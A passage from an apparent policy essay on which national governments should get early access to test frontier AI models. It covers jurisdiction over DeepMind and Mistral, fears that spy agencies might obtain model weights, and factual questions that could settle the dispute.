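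A developer's home government isn't always clear. Britain could claim the first look at a model that Google DeepMind built in London, but the White House could also claim it because DeepMind's parent company is American.

The EU's position is more consistent, because the AI Act already gives Mistral the same duties as its American rivals. But if Congress copied the Act, American officials could ask for the weights of a French model. Europeans who remember ECHELON would then ask what the NSA might do with them, which is the concern American developers raise about AISI and GCHQ.

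### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a government owes to people in other countries. Much of it depends on facts that someone could check:

- **How much does a second government find?** If AISI rarely finds anything serious that CAISI and private testers miss, sharing results would bring most of the benefit at less risk. If it often does, allies should test at the same time.
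- **What does a delay cost?** The case for letting the home government go first is stronger if allies can protect themselves with a warning alone. It is weaker if they need weeks with the model to find out which of their own systems are vulnerable.
- **Does the home government pass on what it finds?** Allies could compare American warnings with what they later discover in the released model. Serious omissions would be a reason to insist on their own tests.
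- **What happens to a developer's material inside a foreign government?** Developers would have much less to fear from AISI if it never used section 19 to give their secrets to GCHQ, or did so only to fix urgent flaws. Regular transfers for spying would justify giving it far less.
- **Do testers hold back criticism to keep their access?** Someone with access to AISI's private reports could compare them with what it published, and check whether developers gave less access to the institutes that criticised them most. If so, the case for a legal right to test would be much stronger.
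- **Can a secure enclave handle the largest models?** If it can, a developer could admit more governments without showing them its weights, although each would still learn what the model can do.
- **How long does a new ability stay rare?** If models with public weights catch up within a few months, keeping an ally out protects a secret only briefly. But those months may be when early access is worth most, both to defenders and to spies.
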